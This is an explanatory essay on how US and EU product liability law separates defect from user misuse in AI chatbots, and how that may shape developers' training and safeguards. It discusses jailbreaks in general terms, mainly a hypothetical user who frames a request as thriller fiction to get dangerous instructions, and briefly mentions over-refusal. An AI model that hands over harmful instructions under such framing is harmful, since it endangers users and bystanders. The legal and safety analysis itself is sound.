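# How the legal line between product defect and user misuse shapes what AI developers train against

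## Defect, misuse and training: the basic ideas

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products. A manufacturer can respond that the product was sound and the user misused it, and if a court agrees, the user bears some or all of the cost. Judges developed these rules in cases about cars, drugs, ladders and power tools. Injured people and their families now bring the same kind of claim against the developers of AI chatbots. A chatbot's harmful answer can often be described as either a defect or the result of misuse, because it usually follows something the user typed. Developers cannot work on every behaviour at once, so they choose which ones to train out of their models before release. The legal label may influence that choice, because a company has a stronger reason to fix behaviour it will have to pay for than behaviour it can blame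 on someone else.

OpenAI has described the same kind of output as both a bug and the result of misuse. On 27 December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, alleging among other things that OpenAI's models could reproduce Times articles nearly word for word, which researchers call regurgitation. In a post of 8 January 2024, *OpenAI and journalism*, OpenAI (2024) described regurgitation as "a rare bug" that it was working to drive to zero. In the same post, it accused the newspaper of "misuse", writing that the Times seemed to have pasted long excerpts of its own articles into the prompts and that deliberately manipulating a model into regurgitating broke the terms of service.

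Seven weeks later, OpenAI's lawyers described the problem as both a bug and misuse in one sentence of their motion to dismiss the suit. They accused the Times of "targeting and exploiting a bug" with "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use", and added in parentheses that OpenAI had committed to addressing the bug. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reprinted the motion's opening in *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a page the company still updates, calls the prompting "a clear misuse of our products".

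A product can have a defect that a user exploits, just as a lock can have a flaw that a burglar exploits. In an argument over who should pay, though, the defect counts against the developer while the misuse helps its case, and much depends on how unusual the user's behaviour was. OpenAI told the court that normal people do not use its products this way. The Times replied in March 2024 that the opening words or sentences of an article had been enough to draw out the memorised text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts*, 2024). It called the hacking accusation "as irrelevant as it is false" (Law360, *NY Times Says OpenAI Is 'Grandstanding' In Dismissal Bid*, 2024).

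OpenAI has since quantified "rare" in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). Its lawyers report that an expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction of the publishers' articles. The expert also tried to extract 19 articles using more than 9,400 adversarial prompts, and recovered 2.3 per cent of the text on average. The News Plaintiffs (2026), as the Times and its fellow publishers call themselves, dispute the sample. In a motion for sanctions, they allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations and that its substitutions skewed the 20 million. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practice, according to Mealey's report *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

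In September 2026 the parties in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that Stein would decide "in the coming months" whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027. The main dispute is over fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI on fair use, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). Stein had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Because the claims concern copyright, his ruling need not settle whether regurgitation is a defect under product liability law.

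### The legal terms

Tort law deals with civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. A cyclist knocked down by a driver can sue in tort even though they had no contract. Many tort claims rest on negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. A driver who was reading a text message was negligent, but one who was watching the road when the cyclist swerved into it probably was not.

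Under strict liability, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was. If a bottle of lemonade bursts in a customer's hand because the glass had a flaw, the customer has to prove the flaw, the injury and that one caused the other. The bottler then has to pay even if its inspections were as good as anyone's.

Lawyers sort product defects into three kinds, and a ladder will do for all of them:

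- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan in a particular unit. One ladder leaves the factory with a cracked rung.
- A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, shared by every unit, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The hinge on this model gives way whenever the climber leans to one side.
- A failure to warn is a defect that consists of missing or inadequate warnings or instructions. The ladder is well made, but it is aluminium, and no label tells the buyer to keep it away from live wires.

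American courts disagree about the test for a defective design, and some use tests that depend on reasonableness even though the liability is called strict.

Misuse is use of a product in a way its maker did not intend. Foreseeable misuse is misuse that the maker should have expected, and so may have to design against. For example, kitchen chairs are made for sitting, but a manufacturer should expect people to stand on them to change light bulbs. It has much less reason to expect someone to prop up a car with a chair and crawl underneath. A defendant who argues that the harm came from improper use and not from a defect is raising the misuse defence. This defence is weaker the more predictable the use was.

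Copies of a given AI model are identical, so there is little basis for claiming a manufacturing defect. The law firm K&L Gates, in *AI Product Liability* (2026), found that plaintiffs instead plead design defect, based on missing or weak safeguards and on how the product interacts with people; failure to warn, about the system's limits and foreseeable misuse; and negligence in testing and monitoring. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT fostered emotional dependency and contributed to their son's self-harm, and their pleadings focus on its safeguards and its behavior in a crisis. K&L Gates noted that plaintiffs have a tactical reason to focus on design, because defendants often describe a chatbot's answers as speech, and challenging the design of the whole product avoids that argument. Such a challenge also brings the developer's training decisions before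 the court, because what a model refuses or answers is now part of its design.

### How a developer trains against a behaviour

A language model is first trained to predict text. In a brief filed in the book authors' parallel case, OpenAI (2026) illustrates this with the fragment "drink red wine with". The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, perhaps 35 per cent to "chicken" and 20 per cent to "beef". An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that produce its predictions. This stage, called pretraining, repeats the process millions of times.

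Pretraining produces a fluent model but does not teach it which outputs to avoid. OpenAI makes this point about regurgitation. A model learns a passage that appears hundreds of times in its training data as a common pattern, whether the passage is an idiom, a public-domain speech or a page from a popular copyrighted book. It reproduces the Gettysburg Address and a much-quoted paragraph from a bestseller by the same mechanism. Someone has to decide that reproducing the bestseller is a failure, and the reason in this case is legal.

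A training target is a behaviour that a developer has singled out in this way and collects data on. The work usually begins with a written rule. For regurgitation, the rule might be that the model should not reproduce long passages of copyrighted text and should offer a summary instead. Staff or contractors, often with help from other models, then write example conversations in which a user asks for a chapter of a recent novel and the assistant replies as the rule requires. Training on such examples, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning, makes similar replies more likely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's description of its own post-training, the stage after pretraining, as starting with "a broad set of ideal" responses.

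No set of examples covers every request, so developers add a grader, which can be a person, a program or, very often, another model. The model being trained produces several answers to the same request, the grader scores each one against the rule, and a training algorithm shifts the parameters towards the answers that scored well. Repeating this over many requests is called reinforcement learning. If the grader gives high scores to any refusal, the finished model will also refuse harmless requests, such as a request to recite the Gettysburg Address. This is called over-refusal.

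Before release, the developer tests the trained model on prompts it kept out of training. It also has red teams, people whose job is to get around the safeguards, attack the model. Some of their attacks are jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. A model that passes these tests may still be released with filters, separate programs that check the user's request or the model's answer and can block either one, regardless of what the model has learned.

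OpenAI has described in some detail how it used these tools against regurgitation, though as a defendant describing its own conduct. It removed duplicate passages from its training data, first exact copies and later near-copies. It adjusted pretraining so that the model would not return to the same excerpt until it had been through the whole dataset. It trained the models to recognise and refuse requests for copyrighted text. It also built a filter that checks answers while the model is still generating them. Comparing every answer with trillions of words of training data would be impractical, so the filter uses a bloom filter, a compact index that can quickly rule out a match but occasionally gives a false alarm. OpenAI filled the index with sequences that its own tests had shown to be prone to regurgitation. It added the filter after people had begun using the models. In March 2026 a magistrate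 judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs that predate the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Developers limit how much of this work they do because it takes staff time and computing power, and because a clumsy safeguard makes the product worse for people doing nothing wrong.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that developers work harder on failures they expect to pay for than on failures they can attribute to users.

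Simple arithmetic shows why one might expect this. Suppose a harm has an expected cost of *H* a year, and a safeguard costing *C* a year would prevent a fraction *r* of it. The safeguard is worth having for society when *rH* is greater than *C*. A developer that considers only its legal bills builds it when *srH* is greater than *C*, where *s* is its liability share, the fraction of the harm's expected cost that it expects to pay itself. To take invented figures, suppose the expected harm is $10 million a year and a safeguard costing $2 million a year would prevent half of it. Society gains $5 million for its $2 million. With a liability share of 80 per cent, the developer saves $4 million and builds the safeguard. With a share of 10 per cent, it saves $500,000 and, on these grounds alone, does not. The hypothesis predicts neglect in cases like the second, where the harm is predictable and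 the safeguard worthwhile but others bear most of the harm's cost.

The most direct evidence that liability shapes training would be internal documents showing that developers chose which failures to train against because of legal exposure. Timing would also support the claim if developers tended to add safeguards after a lawsuit, ruling or new statute that increased their share of liability for a harm, but not for harms whose legal position had stayed the same. One could also compare how thoroughly developers test for two harms of similar severity and frequency, one that courts tend to blame on the developer and one they tend to blame on the user.

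The claim that the legal line between defect and misuse shapes what developers train against would be less plausible if developers spent heavily on preventing harms that the law would mostly blame on the user, such as a criminal's deliberate use of a model to build a weapon. It would also be less plausible if safeguards appeared well before any serious prospect of liability, or if developers' priorities stayed the same after the law changed.

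Other causes can produce the same pattern. Companies also respond to bad publicity, business customers, regulators and the convictions of their own staff, and a failure that alarms a jury is likely to alarm these people too. Some failures are also easier to fix than others. The causation may also run the other way, because a company that cannot stop a behaviour has a strong incentive to call it misuse.

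Regurgitation shows how hard the evidence can be to interpret. OpenAI says it was removing duplicates from its training data by 2019, about four years before the Times sued. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a model that memorises passages learns less about language in general, so the company had good reason to remove duplicates regardless of copyright law. Refusal training and the output filter are more informative, since neither makes the model better at prediction. OpenAI says refusal training was among its earliest uses of post-training and that it kept improving it through 2023 and 2024, so this work began before the suit and continued well after it.

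Even in the post that accused the Times of misuse, OpenAI wrote that it was making its systems "more resistant to adversarial attacks" of this kind. That is hard to reconcile with any version of the hypothesis in which the label alone settles a developer's priorities. It fits better with the version based on liability share, because a copyright owner can sue the developer no matter who typed the prompt, and blaming the user does little to get rid of that claim.

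## How American courts separate a defect from misuse

Blaming the user can help a developer far more when the claim concerns an injury. A court may reduce what the developer owes because the user was careless, or decide that it owes nothing. Most of the rules are state law and vary by state. California's courts shaped many of the best-known rules, and Georgia's supreme court has applied that state's rules to a phone app.

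Whether a chatbot counts as a product is a separate dispute. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, found that courts tend to ask whether a particular feature works like an ordinary product component, rather than rule on software in general. If a claim passes that test, the court asks much the same questions it would ask about a physical product such as a ladder.

One example can illustrate all of them. A man tells a chatbot that he is writing a thriller and asks how a character would carry out a dangerous procedure. The model normally refuses such requests, but it answers because of the story, and its instructions work in real life. The man follows them in his garage and starts a fire that burns him and his neighbour. Each of them sues the developer, which responds that the man lied to get the answer.

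### Is the design defective?

In 1970 Ray Barker was using a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift, to raise lumber on steeply sloping ground at a building site in Santa Cruz, California. When the load seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a piece of falling lumber hit him as he scrambled away. Barker blamed the loader's design, which had no roll bar, seat belts or outriggers (arms that extend to the ground to steady a machine). The manufacturer's experts testified that the loader was stable on the terrain it was meant for and that Barker had misused it on a slope. The trial judge told the jurors to ask whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous "for its intended use", and they sided with the manufacturer by ten votes to two.

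In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California overturned that verdict and let plaintiffs prove a design defect in either of two ways. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, which many other states call risk-utility, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. A manufacturer could therefore no longer win just by showing that it had intended the product for something else. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a model instruction for judges to read to juries, covers products "used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way".

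The consumer-expectations test suits dangers familiar from everyday life. A bus passenger named Campbell sued General Motors because she had no grab bar within reach when a sharp turn threw her from her seat. She needed only photographs of the interior to get her case to a jury, because jurors know what riding a bus is like. Terri Soule broke both ankles when another car skidded into her Camaro and a wheel collapsed backwards, crumpling the floor beneath the pedals. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), however, the Supreme Court of California held that her jury should not have used the consumer-expectations test, since ordinary experience does not tell a driver how a car's frame should hold up in a particular collision. The court upheld her $1.65 million award because the mistake had not affected the verdict.

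Jurors could probably apply the consumer-expectations test to a chatbot that urged a child to hurt himself. They have much less basis for deciding how well a language model should resist a made-up story, so a court would probably apply the risk-benefit test to the thriller case.

Under that test, jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. California's burden of proof is unusually favourable to plaintiffs. Once the plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, according to the jury instruction in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, a guide from an association for claims professionals.

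Many other states put more of the burden on the plaintiff. An influential source is the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under section 2, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff generally has to identify that alternative. A restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but Georgia's courts similarly ask whether the manufacturer failed to adopt a reasonable, safer design.

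In the arithmetic of safeguards, an alternative design is reasonable roughly when *rH* is greater than *C*, which is also when it is worth having for society. *C* includes the burden on users as well as the developer's spending. A model that refused to write any fiction about crime would have stopped the man in the garage, but it would be useless to thriller writers, and a jury could fairly reject it as an alternative design. A model that wrote the scene but left out the working details would barely burden novelists, because a procedure in a novel does not have to work in real life. If the developer could have trained its model to do that reliably, the neighbour has a strong case.

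Plaintiffs often point to a competitor's product as the safer alternative. Barker's side showed that some other loaders came with outriggers, and Soule's experts cited the frame of the Ford Mustang. The neighbour's lawyers would give the same thriller prompt to rival models. If those models wrote a harmless scene, the developer would have trouble arguing that nobody could have built a safer model. Whether the man was really writing a novel matters much less, since the model could not check and would have given an honest novelist the same answer.

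### Would a warning have been enough?

The developer might point out that its model called the procedure dangerous and told the man not to try it. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, relied on a warning in *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc* (Supreme Court of Georgia, 2022), a case about the app's Speed Filter, which printed a user's speed on a photo or video. In September 2015, Christal McGee drove into the back of Wentworth Maynard's car at 107 miles an hour. According to the complaint, she had just told her passengers that she was trying to reach 100 to post it on Snapchat. Snap replied that the filter showed first-time users the message "Please, DO NOT Snap and drive", and that its terms of use prohibited illegal purposes. The trial judge agreed that McGee had broken the causal chain by disregarding both.

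On appeal, however, the Supreme Court of Georgia listed the warning among the alleged facts that could show Snap had foreseen the danger, since a company has little reason to warn people against something it never expected them to do. The effectiveness of warnings is also only one of many factors Georgia juries weigh when judging a design. The Restatement similarly says that a warning is no substitute for a safer design when the manufacturer can reasonably design the danger out and the warning would leave much of it in place.

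Failure to warn is a separate claim. In California, according to CLM, the plaintiff must prove that ordinary consumers would not have recognised the risk and that a better warning would have made a real difference. The man in the garage would struggle to prove either, because he invented the thriller to get something he knew was dangerous. He would do better if the model had described a hazardous step as safe. His neighbour never saw the conversation, so no on-screen warning could have protected her directly, and her case rests almost entirely on the design.

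### Was the use foreseeable?

To avoid strict liability entirely because of misuse, a California manufacturer must prove that someone misused or modified the product after it left the manufacturer's possession. Under the Judicial Council of California's instruction 1245, it must also prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", and therefore counts as the sole cause of the harm. The council introduced the instruction in 2009 and revised it three times by the end of 2013. Its most recent supplement changed none of the product liability instructions (Judicial Council of California, 2026).

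The plaintiff must first produce some evidence that the accident happened during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The manufacturer then has the burden of proving misuse. Mondaq's *Products Liability Update* (2012) reports that the council's drafting committee took years to work out this division, because some earlier cases had required plaintiffs to disprove misuse and others had required defendants to prove it.

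The misuse defence sometimes succeeds. In *Perez v. VAS*, a 2010 case about an industrial rewinding machine, the trial court found the worker's misuse so extreme that it was the sole cause of his injury, and the appeal court upheld the finding. More often the question goes to a jury. When the gun maker Glock argued in 2012 that a man had caused his own injuries by failing to store his pistol safely, the appeal court refused to decide the case without a trial. It held that jurors should decide foreseeability unless the undisputed facts leave no room for reasonable disagreement. This matters even to developers who expect to win because, as Ulmer and colleagues observed, a defendant may have to hand over its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments long before anyone rules on its best argument.

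In the Snapchat case, Georgia's Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer's duty to design safe products does not extend to people hurt by someone else's intentional, wrongful misuse. The Supreme Court of Georgia rejected this blanket exception. Who was using the product, and how, can help show whether a danger was foreseeable, but a manufacturer must still take reasonable care over the dangers it could foresee. The Maynards' claim could proceed because they alleged that Snap knew drivers were making a game of reaching 100 miles an hour, had designed its products to encourage this, and knew of at least one earlier crash.

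An earlier federal ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), arose from a similar crash. In May 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour, minutes after one of the passengers opened the Speed Filter. Snap gave users trophies without explaining how to earn them. The parents of two of the men alleged that many users believed a photo taken at 100 miles an hour would earn one, and that Snap knew or should have known this from news articles, a petition, at least three accidents and another lawsuit. The trial court had dismissed the case under Section 230, a federal law that stops courts from treating internet companies as the publishers of other people's posts.

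The Ninth Circuit reinstated the suit because the parents were challenging the combination of filter and rewards, which Snap had designed itself. The court cited a Wisconsin rule that manufacturers must foresee "all reasonable uses and misuses" of their products. The judges had to assume the allegations were true, and they did not decide whether the design was defective or had caused the crash. In *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, the internet-law scholar Eric Goldman (2021) thought Section 230 would probably still apply whenever an alleged design defect produces third-party content, and predicted that the parents would probably lose anyway. The Georgia case is apparently still ongoing, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

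The Snap cases give limited help to plaintiffs who sue AI developers. Snap's filter measured the speed that made the driving dangerous, and the alleged rewards gave users a reason to drive faster. A chatbot that gives instructions because a request is framed as fiction does not encourage danger in the same way. But developers want people to use chatbots for fiction, so asking for a scene in a thriller is an intended use. The misuse comes when the man follows the instructions, and a developer that trained its model to refuse the same request without the story evidently expected that someone might follow them.

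The developer's position is stronger if the answer was hard to get. Suppose the man had spent weeks writing software to generate thousands of garbled prompts and had pieced the procedure together from fragments across several accounts. A jury might call that highly extraordinary, but would be less likely to if the same software were free to download and the developer knew about it. The instruction treats modification the same way as misuse, so retraining an openly released model to remove its refusals would raise the same question about what the developer should have expected.

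The requirement that the misuse happen after the product left the manufacturer's possession is also hard to apply to hosted chatbots. A ladder maker cannot change a ladder it has already sold, but a developer runs the model on its own computers and can update it after seeing how people use it. Misuse that nobody could have predicted at launch may therefore be predictable by the next update. The Supreme Court of Georgia similarly noted that Snapchat kept installing updates, so the Maynards might be able to show that Snap had released new versions after learning how drivers used the filter.

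### Did someone else's act break the chain of causation?

The manufacturer of a defective product is not liable for everything that follows. A superseding cause is a later event so unexpected that the law stops holding the original wrongdoer responsible. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) covers misconduct by a third party. The defendant must prove that the misconduct came later, that a reasonable person would find it highly unusual, that the defendant had no reason to expect it, and that it led to a different kind of harm than the defendant should have expected. California's courts have added that the risk of harm has to be foreseeable, not the particular act that causes it.

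Georgia's rule is similar, but it also depends on whether the defendant's own conduct triggered the later act. In a 1965 case before the state's supreme court, service station employees had made loud noises to attract customers, and a passing driver's inattention led to a collision. The court held that the noise was not a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the injury for the law to count it. Drivers do not usually stop watching the road because of noise from a service station. If the Maynards can prove their account of the Speed Filter, their case is much stronger, because speeding was the purpose of the game.

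A user's crime does not automatically break the chain of causation. McGee pleaded no contest to causing serious injury by vehicle, and the trial judge thought her offence cleared Snap. Goldman points out in *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software* that the appeals court treated her crime as one more factor in deciding what Snap should have foreseen. California's separate jury instruction for crimes and intentional wrongs, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), also requires the defendant to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen someone taking advantage of the situation in that way.

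If the man with the thriller had set fire to his neighbour's house on purpose, the developer would argue that the arson was a superseding cause. That argument would be hard to win if the developer had trained its model to refuse such requests because criminals might use the answers. It would be easier to win if he had used the text for something different, such as forging a threatening letter from a business rival, since the refusals were not meant to prevent forgery.

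Courts have been more willing to find that suicide breaks the chain of causation. The traditional view is that suicide is a deliberate act, for which a merely careless defendant is not responsible. California's Court of Appeal recognised an exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960): a defendant whose negligence causes a mental illness can be liable if the illness leaves the person unable to control the suicidal impulse. Hospitals and prisons may also be liable when they fail to protect someone in their care. Because of these exceptions, it matters that the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that ChatGPT fostered their son's dependency. If the product helped to create his state of mind, his death is harder to describe as an independent act. When a user asks about a fictional character's suicide, a developer has much less reason for concern if the user has spent a week discussing plot and dialogue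 than if he has described his own despair in the same chat.

A jailbreak is more likely to break the chain of causation when the developer's safeguards were sound. If a model gives way to the first made-up story, getting past its refusals takes no unusual effort, and the developer should have expected people to do it. If only a team of specialists could have got through, their success looks more extraordinary. But a developer with sound safeguards usually wins before the court reaches causation, because a model is not defective under the risk-benefit test if no reasonable design would have stopped the jailbreak. The Judicial Council of California's drafters make the same point about products in general, noting that if misuse really were the sole cause, there would be no defect.

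A jailbreak can still be foreseeable when a developer has good safeguards. Developers employ red teams because they expect attacks, and they can know that people will lie to a chatbot without predicting the exact wording of a prompt. A developer would gain little by avoiding red-teaming to plead ignorance, because the foreseeability standard includes what it had reason to expect.

A developer with poor safeguards can still win on causation. In Soule's case, General Motors asked the judge to tell the jury that a defect is not a cause if the same injury would have happened with a proper design. The Supreme Court of California agreed that the jury should have heard this. If the man in the garage already owned a book containing the same instructions, or would have got past a reasonable safeguard on his next attempt, the model's poor safeguards made no difference to the fire. Red-team results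 could be the best evidence on causation for either side.

Where a better safeguard would have prevented the fire, the jailbreak usually affects how much of the blame falls on the user. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes treating a system's safety architecture as a proxy for the care the law expects, then dividing culpability among its developers, deployers and users. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) makes a comparable proposal for criminal law, with separate liability for developers and new offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI agent's guardrails.

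### How is the loss divided?

Comparative fault lets a jury divide responsibility by percentages. In California, foreseeable misuse does not defeat a claim, but a careless plaintiff recovers less, as the Judicial Council of California explains in *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability*. The carelessness must have contributed to the injury. Soule was apparently not wearing a seat belt, and the jury found her partly at fault. She still recovered the full award because the jury also found that her conduct had not caused the additional injuries she was suing over.

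Suppose the man and his neighbour each lose $1 million in the garage fire, and a jury assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the man and 40 per cent to the developer. The man would recover $400,000 in California but nothing in Georgia, which bars claims by plaintiffs who are 50 per cent or more responsible.

The neighbour did nothing wrong, so her damages stay at $1 million, but states differ on who pays them. Georgia would generally make the developer pay its 40 per cent share, or $400,000. California makes each wrongdoer liable for all of a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only for its own share of pain and suffering. If her economic losses are $600,000 and the man has no money, the developer pays all $600,000 plus 40 per cent of the remaining $400,000, for a total of $760,000.

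The same findings of fault can therefore leave the developer paying anywhere from nothing to 76 per cent of a victim's losses, depending on the state, whether the victim was the user or a bystander, and whether the user can pay. When the developer plans a safeguard, the share it can expect to pay in liability will be lower than these figures suggest, because some victims never sue and others lose. Defending and settling claims adds to its costs, even for misuse that a jury would have blamed on the user.

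## How European and British law treat foreseeable misuse

If the garage fire had happened in Europe, the neighbour could find it easier to prove a case, and the developer could owe more in damages. The main reason is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive. Member states have to write its rules into their own law and mostly may not make them stricter or more lenient. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, whether installed or used over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

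The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. A chatbot already on sale stays under the old rules until its developer substantially modifies it. Unless a more specific safety rule applies, a substantial modification is a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that was not foreseen in the original risk assessment and that increases the danger or changes the kind of danger. An update or an AI system's continued learning can qualify.

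### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective when it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the particular victim expected, or when it is less safe than the law requires. The public-expectations standard resembles California's consumer-expectations test, but European courts also apply it to complicated products, and the claimant does not have to propose a safer design. A better product on the market does not by itself prove a defect. The neighbour could show that rival models had handled the thriller prompt safely, but she would need to argue that the public was entitled to expect the same from this one.

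The court has to consider all the circumstances, including the "reasonably foreseeable use" of the product. The Commission's 2022 draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, had "use and misuse" here. The final article leaves out misuse, but recital 31 covers it. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which judges use to interpret the articles but cannot apply as rules. Under recital 31, foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", for example when a machine operator's concentration lapses or when groups such as children behave in predictable ways. Recital 46 is worded more narrowly and covers unintended use if it could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

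Children predictably lie about their age, so a developer would struggle to dismiss it as misuse when a 13-year-old tells a chatbot she is 18. The man with the thriller is harder to classify. Lying to a chatbot is usually lawful and certainly predictable, but a judge might well think it unreasonable to try out a fictional character's dangerous procedure in a garage.

Warnings give a developer limited protection. Under recital 31, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by attaching information to it, or escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so a developer cannot use its model's unpredictability as a defence.

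Manufacturers have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere and not by what the company knew. For a hosted chatbot, this defence weakens over time because the relevant period includes the whole time the manufacturer controls the product, and a developer that can still update its model still controls it. Once a jailbreak is public, the developer can hardly argue that the weakness was undiscoverable. States may also drop the defence. Finland excludes it and Germany keeps it in most cases, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation.

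It is less settled whether the directive covers a chatbot's answers, because it does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian newspaper reader who had a toxic skin reaction after following a column's advice to treat pain with grated horseradish. The column said to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. KI-Codex, a blog on AI law, suggests treating the answer as a symptom of defective software instead of as a product itself. That seems the better reading for a chatbot, since generating answers is what the software does, whereas a newspaper's paper and ink have nothing to do with whether its advice is right. Courts have not yet had the chance to decide.

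### Injury, evidence and shared blame

The directive compensates death and personal injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. A user diagnosed with depression caused by conversations with a chatbot could therefore claim without any physical injury, though ordinary distress would not be enough. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Victims of those harms have to claim under some other law, so the directive does not add to the developer's liability for them.

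A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and to do that against an AI developer she would probably need its internal documents. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The developer may also have to compile new documents from its records. American litigants are used to demanding such disclosure, but it is a big change in parts of Europe. Reed Smith notes that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new duty goes beyond the country's existing rules. It also notes that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers. A claimant might therefore obtain a memo about which red-team findings to leave unfixed.

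The court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose evidence it should. It must also presume one if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use. If the claimant proves a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

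Article 10 also has a presumption that seems well suited to cases about language models. It applies when, even after disclosure, technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect or the causal link. She then has to show only that whichever she cannot prove is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and it does not require her to explain how the AI system's characteristics make her case difficult. The developer can rebut any of Article 10's presumptions, and its test results would be the obvious evidence to use.

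The rules on shared blame could cost developers the most. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, Article 13 forbids the court to reduce the manufacturer's liability. In the garage fire, the developer's share of the neighbour's $1 million loss was $400,000 in Georgia and $760,000 in California. If a European court found the model defective, the developer would owe her the full amount, assuming national law compensates her for pain and suffering. The developer might recover some of that from the man if he could pay. His own claim would be weaker, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation to a victim who was at fault. Article 15 prevents a developer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

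The directive does not bind private companies until a state transposes it into national law, and much of that legislation is late. In about August 2026, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, but it could find no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, and that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Sweden is set to miss the deadline by about three weeks, because the bill that a parliamentary committee backed in November would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). In a country that is late, an injured user has to sue under the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as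 they can.

### Misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on developers that apply before anyone is hurt. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This definition is broader than the wording in the Product Liability Directive's recitals because the behaviour does not have to be lawful or reasonable.

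Providers of high-risk systems, which include those for screening job applicants, grading exams and assessing credit, have to use this definition. Under Article 9, the provider must estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use, take measures against them and keep the assessment up to date. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants should consider whether managers will also use it to pick people for redundancy. The provider's instructions must describe any foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

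These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of a product already subject to safety checks, such as a medical device.

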